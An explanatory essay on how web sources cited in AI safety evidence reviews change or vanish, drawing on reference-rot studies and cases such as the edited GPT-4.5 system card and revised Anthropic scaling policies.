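# Sources that change or disappear in reviews of AI safety evidence

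## How a cited source can change, and why it matters for AI safety

An evidence review gathers and weighs existing studies and reports on a question, often for people who have to make a decision. Health services have relied on such reviews for decades. Governments now use them for AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. One example is the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote its second edition with technical feedback from a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The report is meant to inform policy, but it does not recommend any specific policies.

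Almost every claim in a review rests on a document that someone else wrote and controls. In AI safety, that document is often a web page, a preprint (a paper posted online before or without peer review), a forum post or a file on a company's website. Its owner can usually edit, replace or delete it after the review comes out. A policymaker who follows the reference a year later may find a different text or none.

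### Who audits a review

A review is auditable if someone who had no part in it can take any claim, find the passage the claim rests on, and judge whether the passage supports it. Medicine has detailed rules for reporting systematic reviews, which are evidence reviews that follow explicit methods to answer a clearly stated question. *The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021) lists 27 items that reviewers should report so that readers get a transparent, complete and accurate account of the work. A companion paper, *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration*, explains that decision makers need to judge how trustworthy the findings are and whether they apply to their own case, and that other researchers need to be able to repeat or update the review.

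A legislator's staff may need to confirm a sentence before a member repeats it in a hearing. Parliaments noticed early that cited web pages might not last. In July 2002, according to Hansard (2002), the official record of UK parliamentary debates, a member asked the Deputy Prime Minister how long documents cited in parliamentary answers stayed on his department's website. Mr Leslie replied that an answer might refer members to paper copies in the parliamentary libraries or to material on the department's website. Unlike those paper copies, a web page is something the department can change or remove after it has been cited. *UK Government Web Continuity* (Spencer, Sheridan and colleagues, 2009) describes how the government later turned to long-term storage of its web pages because the links in Hansard had not lasted.

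If a regulator bases a rule on a test result from a company's own report, the company may dispute what the report said at the time, and the regulator will need the original text. A later review team has to work out whether a number differs from the one in the previous edition because new evidence came in or because the old source changed. This happens often in a living review, which a team updates as new evidence appears, with a date or number on each edition.

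A review can report its methods well and still be hard to audit. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations of language models fail, follows the PRISMA reporting principles, but outsiders can get its search record and screening documents only by asking the corresponding author. An audit therefore depends on getting a reply, perhaps years later. The editorial *PRISMA 2020* (Roever, Page and Moher, 2026) lists opaque methods and inconsistent reporting among the faults that can make a review's conclusions unreliable.

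The checklist also has a gap. One item calls for the date on which the reviewers last searched or consulted each database, website or other source, but a review can satisfy it in full without stating which version of each document they read. Page and colleagues wrote the checklist mainly for reviews of health interventions, though their definition of a report includes preprints, unpublished manuscripts and government documents.

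### Why the evidence sits on web pages

AI safety researchers tend to publish first on preprint servers, and many papers go no further. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), a survey of work on giving AI systems human values, lists as one of its limitations that researchers often upload papers quickly to arXiv, the field's largest preprint server, without peer review. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) covered mainly peer-reviewed research, but used snowball sampling (following citations to and from papers already found) to catch newer work that had not yet been peer-reviewed. For *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks drawn from earlier classifications, the researchers searched seven preprint servers as well as the journal index Scopus.

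Company documents also matter because outsiders mostly cannot produce the same evidence. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up during development and how their models did in internal tests, and that they keep much of this private. Building a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so independent teams cannot repeat the work. Companies also have internal models more capable than the ones they sell. A system card is a developer's report on a model's safety tests and safeguards, released with the model, and it may be the only public account of those tests. A model card is a shorter description of a model, its uses and its limits, and is often published with the model's files.

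Companies expect to revise some of the documents that reviews cite. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated a safety framework, which describes how a company plans to manage risks as its models become more capable. The survey *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (2024) cites OpenAI's safety posts and notes that the company keeps updating them.

On forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, researchers post early results, objections to other people's papers, and long arguments that never become articles. A reviewer who wants to represent a dispute fairly may find one side of it only in these posts.

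Of the first 40 references in the *International AI Safety Report*, 20 are preprints, 15 are company documents and 5 are papers in journals or conference proceedings. Many of the 40 are cited in a table of example AI systems, so the proportions are probably different elsewhere in the report. Still, a rule that admitted only journal and proceedings papers would have removed 35 of them. Such a rule would give reviewers a more stable reference list but leave them with little to tell policymakers about current models.

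### The ways a source can change

| Change | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Link rot | The cited address no longer leads to the page. | A developer rebuilds its website, and the old address of its safety policy returns an error. |
| Content drift | The address still works, but the content is no longer what the reviewer cited. | A project's homepage carries this month's news where last year's results stood. |
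| Silent edit | The publisher changes the text and puts no notice of the change on it. | A company lowers a figure in a test report and leaves the cover date as it was. |
| Announced revision | The publisher changes the text and marks the change with a version number, date or note. | A research team posts a second version of a preprint with a corrected results table. |
| Withdrawal | The author or publisher gives formal notice that nobody should rely on the document any longer; the text may stay readable. | A journal prints "retracted" above an article and leaves the article in place. |
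| Deletion | The owner removes the text. | A forum user takes down a post that a review had cited. |

These categories overlap because link rot and content drift describe what a reader finds at the address, while the other four describe what somebody did to the text. A deletion usually shows up as link rot, but so does a page that has moved intact to another address. A silent edit shows up as content drift, as does an announced revision if the publisher puts the new text at the old address.

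Link rot and content drift are together called reference rot. In *Scholarly Context Adrift*, Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues (2016) explain why drift is harder to deal with. A dead link produces an error message, but a page whose content has changed loads normally, so the reader can't tell whether it still matches what the author cited. Jones and colleagues found that over three quarters of the references they could compare in their study of scientific articles had drifted.

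One of their examples is the homepage of the IceCube Neutrino Observatory at the University of Wisconsin, which an article cited on 15 August 2009. Archived copies from 8 May and 27 August 2009 differ drastically in content and layout, so a reader who followed the link twelve days after publication could not know which version the article had cited. Yet a table on a University of Hawaii site, cited in 1997, was still identical 19 years later, so the age of a citation is a poor guide to whether the page has changed.

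In *The Micro-Paper*, a proposal for very short citable papers, Elavsky (2023) calls it a findability problem when a blog or social media post moves or disappears, and a problem of honesty when its contents change without a record. "Honesty" is a little harsh for correcting a typing error, but a reader who has only the current text cannot tell whether the publisher corrected a typing error or removed an unwelcome finding.

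### Tools for fixing a source in place

An access date is the day the reviewer opened the source. A persistent identifier is a long-lasting code for a document, such as the DOI of a journal article. A service looks up the code and sends the reader to the document's current location, which protects against link rot as long as somebody maintains the service and its records. The content can still change. For instance, the DOI of an arXiv preprint leads to the newest version.

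A reviewer needs a version pin to identify one exact state of a source. On arXiv, this is the version number. The server keeps earlier versions when authors upload a new one, so a citation of version 1 still leads to that version. For software and model files, the pin is usually a commit identifier, a code that the storage system attaches to each saved state of the files. Most web pages have no version pin.

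A reviewer can make a capture of a source that may change, which is a copy of the page or file saved at a known time, either in a web archive or on the reviewer's own disk. However, the National Archives' *Limitations of the UK Government Web Archive* describes an archived site as a snapshot of what the crawler (the program that visits and copies pages) could reach at that moment, not a full working copy.

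A hash lets other people check that a saved file hasn't changed. It is a short code that a program computes from the file, and changing even one comma gives a different code. If a reviewer prints a PDF's hash in the reference list, anyone who later obtains a copy can run the same program and compare the codes. If they match, the copy is identical to the reviewer's file. A mismatch shows that something has changed, but not what. Nobody can rebuild the document from its hash, so somebody still has to keep the file.

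For each source, a review can keep an evidence record with the claim, the passage that supports it, the version, the dates, the saved copy and the source's current status.

### What an access date leaves out

Suppose an invented developer, Larkfield AI, has a web page on how it releases models. On the morning of 3 March 2026, the page includes the sentence "We will not release a model that fails a safety test." A reviewer reports this promise and cites the page's address, adding "accessed 3 March 2026". That afternoon, the company changes the sentence to "We will review any model that fails a safety test", keeping the same address and posting no notice of the change. In September, a researcher for a parliamentary committee opens the link and finds the weaker sentence.

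She can explain the mismatch in two ways. The company may have made a firm promise and then dropped it, which the committee would want to know, or it may never have promised more than a review, and the reviewer exaggerated. The access date is accurate but doesn't help her choose, because both sentences appeared on the page that day. Even if the edit had come in June, the date wouldn't help, because it records only when the reviewer visited the page, not what the reviewer read there. If the reviewer had kept the sentence and a capture of the page in an evidence record, she could have settled the matter in a few minutes.

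Citing a web page by its address and an access date is ordinary practice. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites the "About" page of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in the field, this way, with an access date of 9 September 2026. Such a citation may well be enough for a general description of an organisation, but it is much weaker support for a claim about the exact wording of a company's commitment.

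Access dates are still worth recording, because later readers can use them to work out which archived copy to look for. Jones and colleagues had no consistent, machine-readable record of when authors had visited the pages they cited, so they had to use each article's publication date instead.

### Accuracy and checkability

The Larkfield page might also claim that the company's latest model refused 98 of 100 dangerous requests. Checking whether the source is accurate takes access to the model and a fresh set of tests. The citation is checkable if readers can confirm that the page gave the figure 98, and for that they need only the page's text.

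People often confuse whether a review reported its source accurately with whether the source was correct. A saved copy with a matching hash can look like proof of the claim inside it, but the hash shows only that the copy hasn't changed, and the claim may still be false. Similarly, a reader who finds 91 on the page today may conclude that the review got the figure wrong, when the reviewers copied 98 correctly and the company later corrected its own mistake.

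Reviewers of AI safety research often have little evidence for judging whether a result is accurate. In a pilot study for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), a coder examined ten papers on alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) and found independent verification of the results in none of them. The sample was small and had only one coder, and the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers with independent verification extends up to 27.8%. Even so, a reviewer in this field will often have to report results that nobody outside the original team has confirmed. The reviewer can still keep a record of exactly what the source claimed, which doesn't require running any experiments.

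That record matters most when a source turns out to be wrong. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026) warns that when flawed research circulates uncorrected, later studies build on unreliable work. When a paper is withdrawn, a review team has to recheck everything it took from it. To find out which of its conclusions are affected, the team needs the version of the paper it originally read.

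## Dead links and changed pages: what has been measured

Two of the largest studies of reference rot in scientific writing come from Hiberlink, a project involving researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory and the University of Edinburgh. The researchers collected more than 3.5 million articles published between 1997 and 2012 from arXiv, the publisher Elsevier, and PubMed Central, an open archive of mostly biomedical papers. They excluded links to other papers, assuming that publishers and archives already maintain those. Of the articles' roughly 4 million links, this left 1,059,742 to ordinary web pages such as project sites and blogs.

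### Links that stopped working

Klein, Van de Sompel and colleagues (2014), in *Scholarly Context Not Found*, tested every link with a program that requested the page and followed any redirects. If the final response wasn't a success code, they tried again two weeks later to rule out a temporary fault, and counted the link as dead if it failed again.

Klein and Van de Sompel (2015) report link rot rates in *Reference rot in web-based scholarly communication and link decoration*. For articles from 2012, the rates were 13% in arXiv papers, 22% in Elsevier papers and 14% in PubMed Central papers. For articles from 2005, they were 18%, 41% and 36%.

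These figures are worded as shares of articles, but the study counted links. In a later post on an LSE blog, the team correctly reported that between 13% and 22% of references were dead less than two years after publication. The difference is large. If each link has a 13% chance of being dead, and links fail independently, an article with ten links has about a 75% chance of containing at least one dead link.

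The paper's subtitle gives a different figure, that one in five articles suffers from reference rot. Klein and colleagues counted an article as affected if any of its web links was dead or had no archived copy made within 14 days of the article's publication. About 75% of the links had no such copy, so the one-in-five figure mostly reflects gaps in web archives. The researchers had not yet compared any page with its earlier text.

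A success code also doesn't show that the page still has the cited content. If a company redirects visitors from a deleted report to its homepage, the link still counts as working.

### Pages that changed

Jones and colleagues used the same set of links to measure content drift. To establish what each page contained when the article came out, they searched 19 web archives for the last capture before the publication date and the first one after it. If both captures had the same text, they assumed the author had cited that text. In August 2015, they fetched the live page and compared it with the capture closest to publication.

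The researchers could compare the text of both captures for 648,253 links. More than half of these pages had already changed between the two captures, which could be months apart, and were excluded. Of the 313,591 links whose captures matched, 67,071 returned nothing from the live web. After a few more exclusions, 241,091 pages remained, and the text had changed on 184,065 of them (76%).

The researchers removed each page's code and scored the remaining text with four similarity measures to detect changes. One responds to small edits and to word order, two look at which characters the texts share, and one gives most weight to distinctive words. The researchers averaged the four scores, each on a scale from 0 to 100, and counted a page as drifted if its average was below 100, so a new copyright year at the foot of a page could count as drift.

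Such drift does not necessarily affect the claim that cites the page. About a third of the original links led to the front page of a site, and the most common was the homepage of the statistics software R, with 6,697 links. An author who cites that page usually wants to credit the software, so a new news item there does not matter. Jones and colleagues accept that drift may matter less for a project's website than for specific content, but they did not test this because it would have required surveying authors and readers. Their 76% therefore does not measure how many claims lost their support.

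Much of the drift was also slight. Among links in arXiv papers from 2012, only about 25% led to unchanged text in August 2015, but about 70% led to text that scored above 80 for similarity. A high score can still hide an important edit, since deleting the word "not" from a promise on a long policy page would barely lower it. Conversely, a page could score poorly because the site rewrote everything around a table of results, even if the cited table had not changed.

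Human readers can judge this better than a similarity score. Jones and colleagues summarise a study by Zittrain and colleagues, who checked by hand whether the web references in US Supreme Court opinions still led to the cited material. By 2014, about half had drifted. In three Harvard law journals, only 27% to 34% of the references still led to the original material. Legal citations usually point to a particular statement, as citations in a policy review do, so these figures may be a better guide for reviewers than the 76%. However, Zittrain and colleagues had no captures from the time of publication, so they had to infer from the surrounding text what the author had meant to cite.

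The 76% may be too low for web pages as a whole, because Jones and colleagues could measure drift only on pages that had not changed around the publication date. They also estimate that reference rot affected 83% of all the links, but this assumes the same drift rate for the pages they could not check, an assumption they call unverifiable.

For 190,150 links, the study found neither a live page nor a capture that reliably matched the cited text, and it concludes that any trace of these references has vanished. That conclusion is too strong, because some of those pages may have a capture from the wrong date, or two captures that differ, and either could still help a reader. The archives had no capture for 151,888 links, including some whose pages were still live. The journal published a *Correction* (2017) less than two months after the study, so a reviewer who quotes the study's figures should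 consult both.

### Pages lost from the wider web

For *When Online Content Disappears* (2024), Pew Research Center sampled just under a million pages from Common Crawl, a service that regularly copies parts of the web. The sample had about 90,000 pages for each year from 2013 to 2023. By October 2023, a quarter of the pages were gone, including 38% of those from 2013, about a fifth of those from 2021 and 8% of those from 2023.

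Pew counted a page as lost only if the server returned one of nine error codes that clearly mean the page or its host no longer exists. It did not measure changes in content, so a page with completely different text counted as accessible. Of the 25% of pages that were lost, 16 percentage points were individual pages missing from sites that still worked, and 9 were pages on sites that no longer existed.

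Pew found a smaller share of dead links than the quarter of old pages that had disappeared. It followed links on about 500,000 government pages from spring 2023, and 6% were dead. Most of the links led to other pages on the same site, so the same organisation controlled both the linking page and the linked page. In the reference sections of Wikipedia articles, which are closer to a review's reference list, 11% of links were dead. Wikipedia also has help that few reviews have, including software that replaces broken links with archived copies.

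Social media posts disappeared faster. Of nearly 5 million posts on Twitter (now X) from March and April 2023, 18% were no longer public by mid-June. About 6% of the posts disappeared and later came back, so a missing post may return.

In April 2026, the Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* looked up Pew's pages in the Wayback Machine, the Archive's own collection of captured pages. According to its summary, the Wayback Machine rescued "roughly 15% of those otherwise dead pages". The table in the same post doesn't support the literal reading of this, that about 85% of the dead pages have no copy there.

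The table covers 5.4 million addresses from Pew's general sample and its news, government and Wikipedia links. Of these, 26% were dead. The Wayback Machine held copies of about 62% of the dead pages, or 16% of the whole set, so only 10% of the set was lost. In the general sample alone, 27% of pages were dead, and about half of those had a copy (13% of the sample). Among pages from 2013, 38% were dead, and only about 38% of the dead pages had a copy (about 15% of all pages from that year).

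A policymaker who read only the summary would think the Wayback Machine far less useful than the table shows. But the real rate is probably lower than 62%. Pew took its sample from Common Crawl, and the Internet Archive acknowledges that it has added recent Common Crawl data to the Wayback Machine, so the last three years look almost completely rescued. The Archive also relied on server codes and did not read the pages. Even when a page has been captured, there may be no capture from the day a reviewer read it.

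### Hosting places compared

AI safety papers often link to code, data or test questions. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Research Artifacts in Software Engineering Publications*, studied such links in software engineering. Of 2,196 papers from four leading conferences between 2017 and 2022, they found 1,487 that linked to such material and opened the links by hand. Overall, 9.4% of the links were dead. The rate was 4.8% for papers from 2022 and 29.8% for papers from 2017.

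| Where the authors put the material | Dead links |
|---|---|
| Temporary drives, such as Dropbox and Google Drive | 32.6% |
| Personal homepages | 11.8% |
| Archiving platforms, such as Zenodo | 7.1% |
| GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code | 6.4% |

A link to a temporary drive can stop working because the sharing period ends or the owner stops sharing the file, while a GitHub link stops working only if the researchers delete or hide the project. Age may also explain part of the gap. Temporary drives and personal or institutional sites held 55.6% of the material from 2017 papers but only 19.7% of that from 2022, so links to them tend to be older and have had longer to fail. The table does not correct for this.

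GitHub's low rate of dead links can also mislead a reviewer who cares about the exact text. Over 90% of the GitHub projects changed after the paper submission deadline, and more than half changed after the conference itself. A plain GitHub link is likely to keep working, but it opens the newest version, which may contain different code or data from what the paper describes. A commit identifier solves this as long as the project stays online.

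### An illustration with 200 web sources

None of these studies was designed to sample AI safety papers or government reviews of AI. A review team that wants a rough estimate of how many of its own sources will change or disappear therefore has to use a rate from another field. Of the three Hiberlink collections, arXiv is the closest match because AI researchers publish there.

Suppose a review cites 200 web pages, not counting preprints and journal articles, and these pages change and disappear at the same rates as those cited in arXiv papers from 2012.

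| What happened to the arXiv links from 2012 | Rate | Out of 200 sources |
|---|---|---|
| Dead within two years | 13% | 26 |
| Text unchanged in August 2015 | about 25% | about 50 |
| Text unchanged or similar (score above 80) in August 2015 | about 70% | about 140 |

About three years after publication, a reader who opened every link would find the original text at about 50 of them and a lightly edited version at about 90. The other 60 or so would be dead or lead to a substantially different page.

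This is only an illustration. The arXiv papers in the study mainly covered physics, mathematics and computer science, and they linked to the web of 2012 and earlier. Company websites may change or disappear at quite different rates. Jones and colleagues cite an early study by Cho and Garcia-Molina in which more than 40% of pages at .com addresses changed every day, compared with fewer than 10% elsewhere. The rows of the table also come from different checks. The dead-link rate covers all the arXiv links from 2012, while the two rates for August 2015 cover only those with matching captures.

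The average rate of link failure is also a poor guide to a single review, because links often fail together. If 40 of a review's 200 sources are on one developer's website, a redesign could break all 40 at once, or the developer might keep every old address working for ten years.

### Official AI pages taken down

A government agency can also remove several sources at once after a change of leadership. In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) removed at least three blog posts on AI published under its former chair, Lina Khan, according to Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan’s Thoughts on AI*. In one, "On Open-Weights Foundation Models", the agency's staff argued for open AI models. Common Dreams' *Trump FTC Deletes Lina Khan-Era Blog Posts* names another, "AI and the Risk of Consumer Harm", and reports that the agency removed the posts without explanation.

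Both articles rely on reporting by the magazine WIRED, so they are effectively one account of the AI posts. The FTC made a larger removal earlier in the year, according to a letter from Senator Warren's office. In March, the letter says, the agency took down all its business-related blog posts from the previous four years, the day before President Trump tried to fire FTC commissioners. Warren is a political opponent of the administration and was writing to object to the firings, but anyone with archived copies of the FTC's website could check her claim.

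A review might have cited "AI and the Risk of Consumer Harm" to show that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) saw AI as a danger to consumers. The FTC published the post, so the review's claim about the past is still true. But a legislator's aide who follows the link can no longer read the post, and she can't tell from a missing page whether the agency has changed its position or only cleared out old posts. She would need a copy of the post to check the review, and a newer FTC statement to report the agency's current view.

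## A sentence removed within hours: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 system card

Unlike the FTC's blog posts, OpenAI's system card for GPT-4.5 stayed online, but it lost a sentence on the day it came out.

OpenAI launched GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. Section 4 of the original system card (OpenAI, 2025) began with the words "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model, but it is OpenAI's largest LLM" (large language model). A "frontier model" usually means a system at the leading edge of what AI can do. OpenAI removed the statement within hours.

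### What the original passage claimed

Section 4 reports tests under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for handling catastrophic risks from its models. The rest of the opening sentence claimed that GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4's computational efficiency by more than ten times. OpenAI then said the new model had more world knowledge, better writing and a more refined personality than earlier models, but no new frontier capabilities compared with its reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. On most of the tests in the section, GPT-4.5 did worse than the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini and than deep research, OpenAI's research tool.

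The results in the card mostly fit that description. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, GPT-4.5 solved 38%, 30 points below deep research. It scored 18% on open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, while deep research scored 28%. Persuasion was an exception. In a game where one model tries to trick another into saying a secret word, GPT-4.5 won 72% of the time and deep research won 24%.

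OpenAI did not define "frontier model" in the card, and the label is open to dispute. The heading of Section 2, "Pushing the frontier of unsupervised learning", refers to the training method OpenAI scaled up for GPT-4.5. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*, a newsletter post, argues that GPT-4.5 was a frontier model, partly because the public had never been able to test a bigger one. However, a model can be the largest its developer has released and still trail smaller reasoning models on coding tests.

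The label also matters for policy because, as thezvi points out in *On GPT-4.5*, some of OpenAI's safety commitments apply only to frontier models. If OpenAI could decide that its largest model was not a frontier model, it could decide when those commitments applied. He asked OpenAI to confirm that GPT-4.5 was a frontier model and that any future model trained with more computing power than its predecessors would count as one too. OpenAI ran its Preparedness tests on GPT-4.5 anyway and rated it medium risk overall, but his worry was more about the precedent.

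### Three accounts of the timing

Kahn (2025) reported in Fortune's *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* that OpenAI released the card alongside the model and deleted the line hours later, "for reasons unclear". The article is timestamped 8:23 p.m. Eastern Time on 27 February, so OpenAI made the edit on launch day, unless Fortune added the remark to the article later.

According to Interconnects, the card was the first material the public could see, before OpenAI's livestream and launch post. The updated card linked from the launch post no longer had the line. This is consistent with Kahn's report if OpenAI launched the model with the original card and changed the link later that day, before the newsletter's author checked it.

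VentureBeat instead reports that someone leaked a version of the card before the announcement, and that OpenAI then published the "actual final system card" without the line. That is hard to reconcile with Kahn's description of the sentence as part of the paper OpenAI released with the model.

A review that mentions the edit has to be careful, because accounts of it differ. If Kahn is right, OpenAI published a statement about its model and then took it back. On VentureBeat's account, the public saw a draft, and OpenAI may have cut the line in ordinary editing. OpenAI could have uploaded a near-final draft by mistake, though the original file looks finished. It came from OpenAI's file server, lists the contributors and includes citation instructions. A reviewer could avoid choosing between the accounts by writing that one version of the card contained the sentence and a later version did not,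 which is true on all three.

OpenAI's motive is even less certain. The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4.5 Feels Like a Letdown But It’s OpenAI’s Biggest Bet Yet* suggests that the company realised too late that the passage was bad publicity, since it was charging far more for a model it had just described as efficient and not at the frontier. This is the author's own belief, and he cites no one at OpenAI. The company may equally have decided that the sentence was wrong or badly worded. The deletion fits either explanation, so a review should not present it as evidence that OpenAI was hiding something.

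### Two versions with the same date

A copy of the PDF taken from OpenAI's file server on 27 February 2025 contains the original passage. According to Interconnects, the link in the launch post leads to the revised version. It is unclear from the accounts whether OpenAI put the new file at the old address or at a new one.

If OpenAI reused the address, a link in a review written that morning would now open the revised text. If it used a new address, the old link might still open the original, while anyone who started from the launch post would get the revision. Two people could then disagree about what the GPT-4.5 system card contains without realising they had different files.

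The cover date would not help a reviewer tell the two versions of the system card apart. The original is dated 27 February 2025, and if OpenAI revised the card that same day, as Kahn's report implies, a correctly updated cover would have the same date. The card's suggested citation, "OpenAI (2025)", also fits either version. The reviewer would need to have recorded the hour of access, the file's hash or the passage itself.

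It is also unclear how much else OpenAI changed. The Algorithmic Bridge says the company removed the "not a frontier model" statement and the claim of a tenfold gain in efficiency. Both were in the same sentence, so one deletion would account for them. But VentureBeat mentions "notable differences" and gives this sentence as one of them, which suggests that there were others. Confirming that the remaining pages are identical would require comparing the two files.

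In June 2026, OpenAI's web page for the *GPT-4.5 system card* still listed the same four risk ratings as the original PDF: medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and low for cybersecurity and model autonomy. The page reproduced the card's introduction but not section 4, so a reader could not have used it to spot the missing sentence.

That page had no notice of any revision. Kahn and Interconnects do not mention one either, and The Algorithmic Bridge says OpenAI changed the document "quietly". This was most likely a silent edit, although only the revised PDF could show whether OpenAI put a note inside it.

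### What the edit does to a citation

A review stating that OpenAI did not consider GPT-4.5 a frontier model looks as doubtful to a reader who has only the revised card as the invented review that quoted Larkfield's promise. OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), adds to the doubt by calling it "our strongest GPT model."

Other claims that a review might take from the card fare differently.

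| Claim in the review | Original card | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI described GPT-4.5 as not a frontier model. | Section 4 supports it. | The card no longer supports it. |
| OpenAI claimed a more than tenfold efficiency gain over GPT-4. | Section 4 supports it. | The card no longer supports it, according to The Algorithmic Bridge. |
| OpenAI rated the model's cybersecurity risk as low. | Section 4 supports it. | OpenAI's page for the card still supports it. |
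| OpenAI considers GPT-4.5 a frontier model. | Section 4 contradicts it. | The deletion alone does not support it. |

The mistake in the last row is easy to make. OpenAI stopped making the claim in that document when it removed the sentence, but it did not claim the opposite. thezvi knew the sentence was gone and still asked for an official statement, because the deletion did not amount to one.

News reports can keep the original claim in circulation. On 28 February, the day after the launch, Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Its Largest AI Model Yet in Research Preview* (2025) reported, citing an OpenAI white paper, that GPT-4.5 does not qualify as a frontier model. This matches the original card, but a reader could easily take it as OpenAI's current position, and a reviewer who cited both the card and the article might think that two sources supported the claim. Because the article only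 repeats the card, it can help to show that the sentence existed but is not further evidence on whether GPT-4.5 was a frontier model.

If the reviewers' point was that GPT-4.5 scored lower than OpenAI's reasoning models on tests of dangerous capabilities, they could also have relied less on the label "frontier" and cited the scores, which are more informative.

### How the original survived

The original passage is unusually well preserved. Besides the stored PDF from OpenAI's server, the reading app Readwise has a text copy of OpenAI (2025) with the same opening to section 4. Interconnects noted the change and offered readers the original card. Several writers also quoted the sentence at the time, including Kahn, who had no obvious reason to invent a line that OpenAI could have denied the same evening.

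The PDF copy keeps the page layout, so a reviewer can cite the passage by page. The Readwise copy keeps the words but loses some table formatting, which could matter for a claim about a test score. A quotation in a news article is weaker evidence of the surrounding text, because the journalist chose where to cut it.

Another copy of the card is on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Its page there, *GPT-4.5-System-Card*, records that a user called reach-vb, whom the site labels as staff, uploaded the PDF. The page lists the commit identifier as 463912d, the file size as 4.09 MB and a SHA-256 hash beginning 54e6ef8e.

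These details do not show which version of the card the file contains. The page gives the file's name and hash but not its text, and a commit identifier could belong to a revised PDF as easily as to the original. Someone would have to open the file and check section 4. A saved copy of the page dates the upload only to "about 14 hours ago", so the reader cannot work out the upload time without knowing when the page was saved.

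The original wording was preserved largely by luck. "Not a frontier model" was an odd thing for OpenAI to write about its largest release, and people who follow AI noticed it at once. If OpenAI had instead changed 18% to 28% in the results on laboratory protocols, newsletters would have been less likely to report it, and a reviewer might have had no copy except her own.

### A card with an update notice

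OpenAI has since handled a revision more openly. Its GPT-5.5 system card includes a notice with the date of the update, 24 April 2026, and the reason for it.

A reader who finds a mismatch between that card and a review therefore knows that an earlier version existed and can check whether the reviewers used it. If the reason OpenAI gives for the change is unrelated to the claim she is checking, she has some grounds to suspect a mistake in the review instead. OpenAI could have given readers of the GPT-4.5 card the same help with a single line, such as "Updated on the evening of 27 February 2025 to remove the statement that GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model".

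Such a notice is still the developer's own account of what it changed. It might leave out a smaller edit made at the same time. Readers need both versions to check the notice, and it does not include the old text.

### When the hash changes but the claim does not

Developers do not always announce their edits, so a review team may want software that downloads each source at regular intervals and reports when its hash changes.

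A web page contains much more than the document a reviewer cites, so its hash can change when the document has not. One tracker that follows OpenAI's system card pages recorded new hashes in August and September 2026 because, according to its own records, links to other articles on those pages had changed. If a company publishes often, its pages could produce a new hash every week without any change to the cards.

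The same method can miss a real edit. The GPT-4.5 page contains the card's introduction but not the disputed passage. If OpenAI had replaced the PDF at the same address, the page's hash could have stayed the same while the review lost its evidence. The meaning of a changed hash therefore depends on which file the program checked.

| What happens | Hash of the web page | Hash of the PDF | Effect on the claim |
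|---|---|---|---|
| The site shows links to different articles. | Changes | Stays the same | None |
| The developer deletes the cited sentence from the PDF and keeps its address. | May stay the same | Changes | The card no longer supports it. |
| The developer saves the same text as a new PDF. | May stay the same | Usually changes | None |

A team can avoid many false alarms by hashing the PDF itself, or only the main text of a web page, but some will remain. PDF files often store their creation time, so two files with identical words can have different hashes. A developer may also correct a spelling mistake on page 3 when the review relies only on a figure on page 20.

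For that reason, when a hash changes, somebody should check the cited passage before anyone edits the review. If the team has kept the old file, a program can list the differences between it and the new version, and a person can judge whether any of them affects the claim.

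## Safety policies rewritten at the same address

OpenAI removed one sentence from the GPT-4.5 system card. Companies also rewrite whole safety policies at the same address, so existing links lead to the new text. Anthropic numbers the versions of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

Anthropic's web page for the policy links to nine versions, from 1.0 (September 2023) to 3.4 (July 2026). Five versions date from 2026, and five of the nine come with a redline, a copy that marks changes from the previous version. An earlier copy of the page lists version 3.3 first. A review that cited "Anthropic's current policy" at this address in June 2026 would have sent readers to a different text by mid-July.

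### The promise to define the next safety level

Anthropic (2023) built version 1.0 around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous biological materials. Each level pairs a set of dangerous capabilities with the protections they require. Anthropic placed its model at the time, Claude 2, at ASL-2. It described ASL-3 in detail but expected definitions of higher levels to date quickly, so it promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". In a later, stricter passage, Anthropic commits to defining the ASL-4 evaluations before it first trains an ASL-3 model.

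In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. The journalist Lovely (2025) pointed out in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that the policy then in force, version 2.2, did not publicly define ASL-4. A company spokesperson told him that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. After the article came out, Anthropic added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4.

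Both sides are partly right. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) sets one threshold at the ability to substantially help a moderately resourced state programme develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic expected a model with that ability to need ASL-4 protections, but left describing them to a future update. As Lovely notes, the 2023 promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model approaching the level, and the newer policy described none in that detail. A review should therefore say which part of ASL-4 was missing.

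In the changelog at the end of version 2.1, Anthropic writes that it has "decided not to maintain a commitment to define ASL-N+1 evaluations" by the time it develops ASL-N models. It explains that capability thresholds do not fall naturally into separate levels, and that it would rather reconsider the whole list each time it upgrades its safeguards. Version 2.1 took effect on 31 March 2025, six weeks before version 2.2, so "quietly" in Lovely's title is not entirely fair. But Anthropic's web page summary of version 2.1 does not mention the dropped commitment, so a reviewer who relied on the summary would have missed the change.

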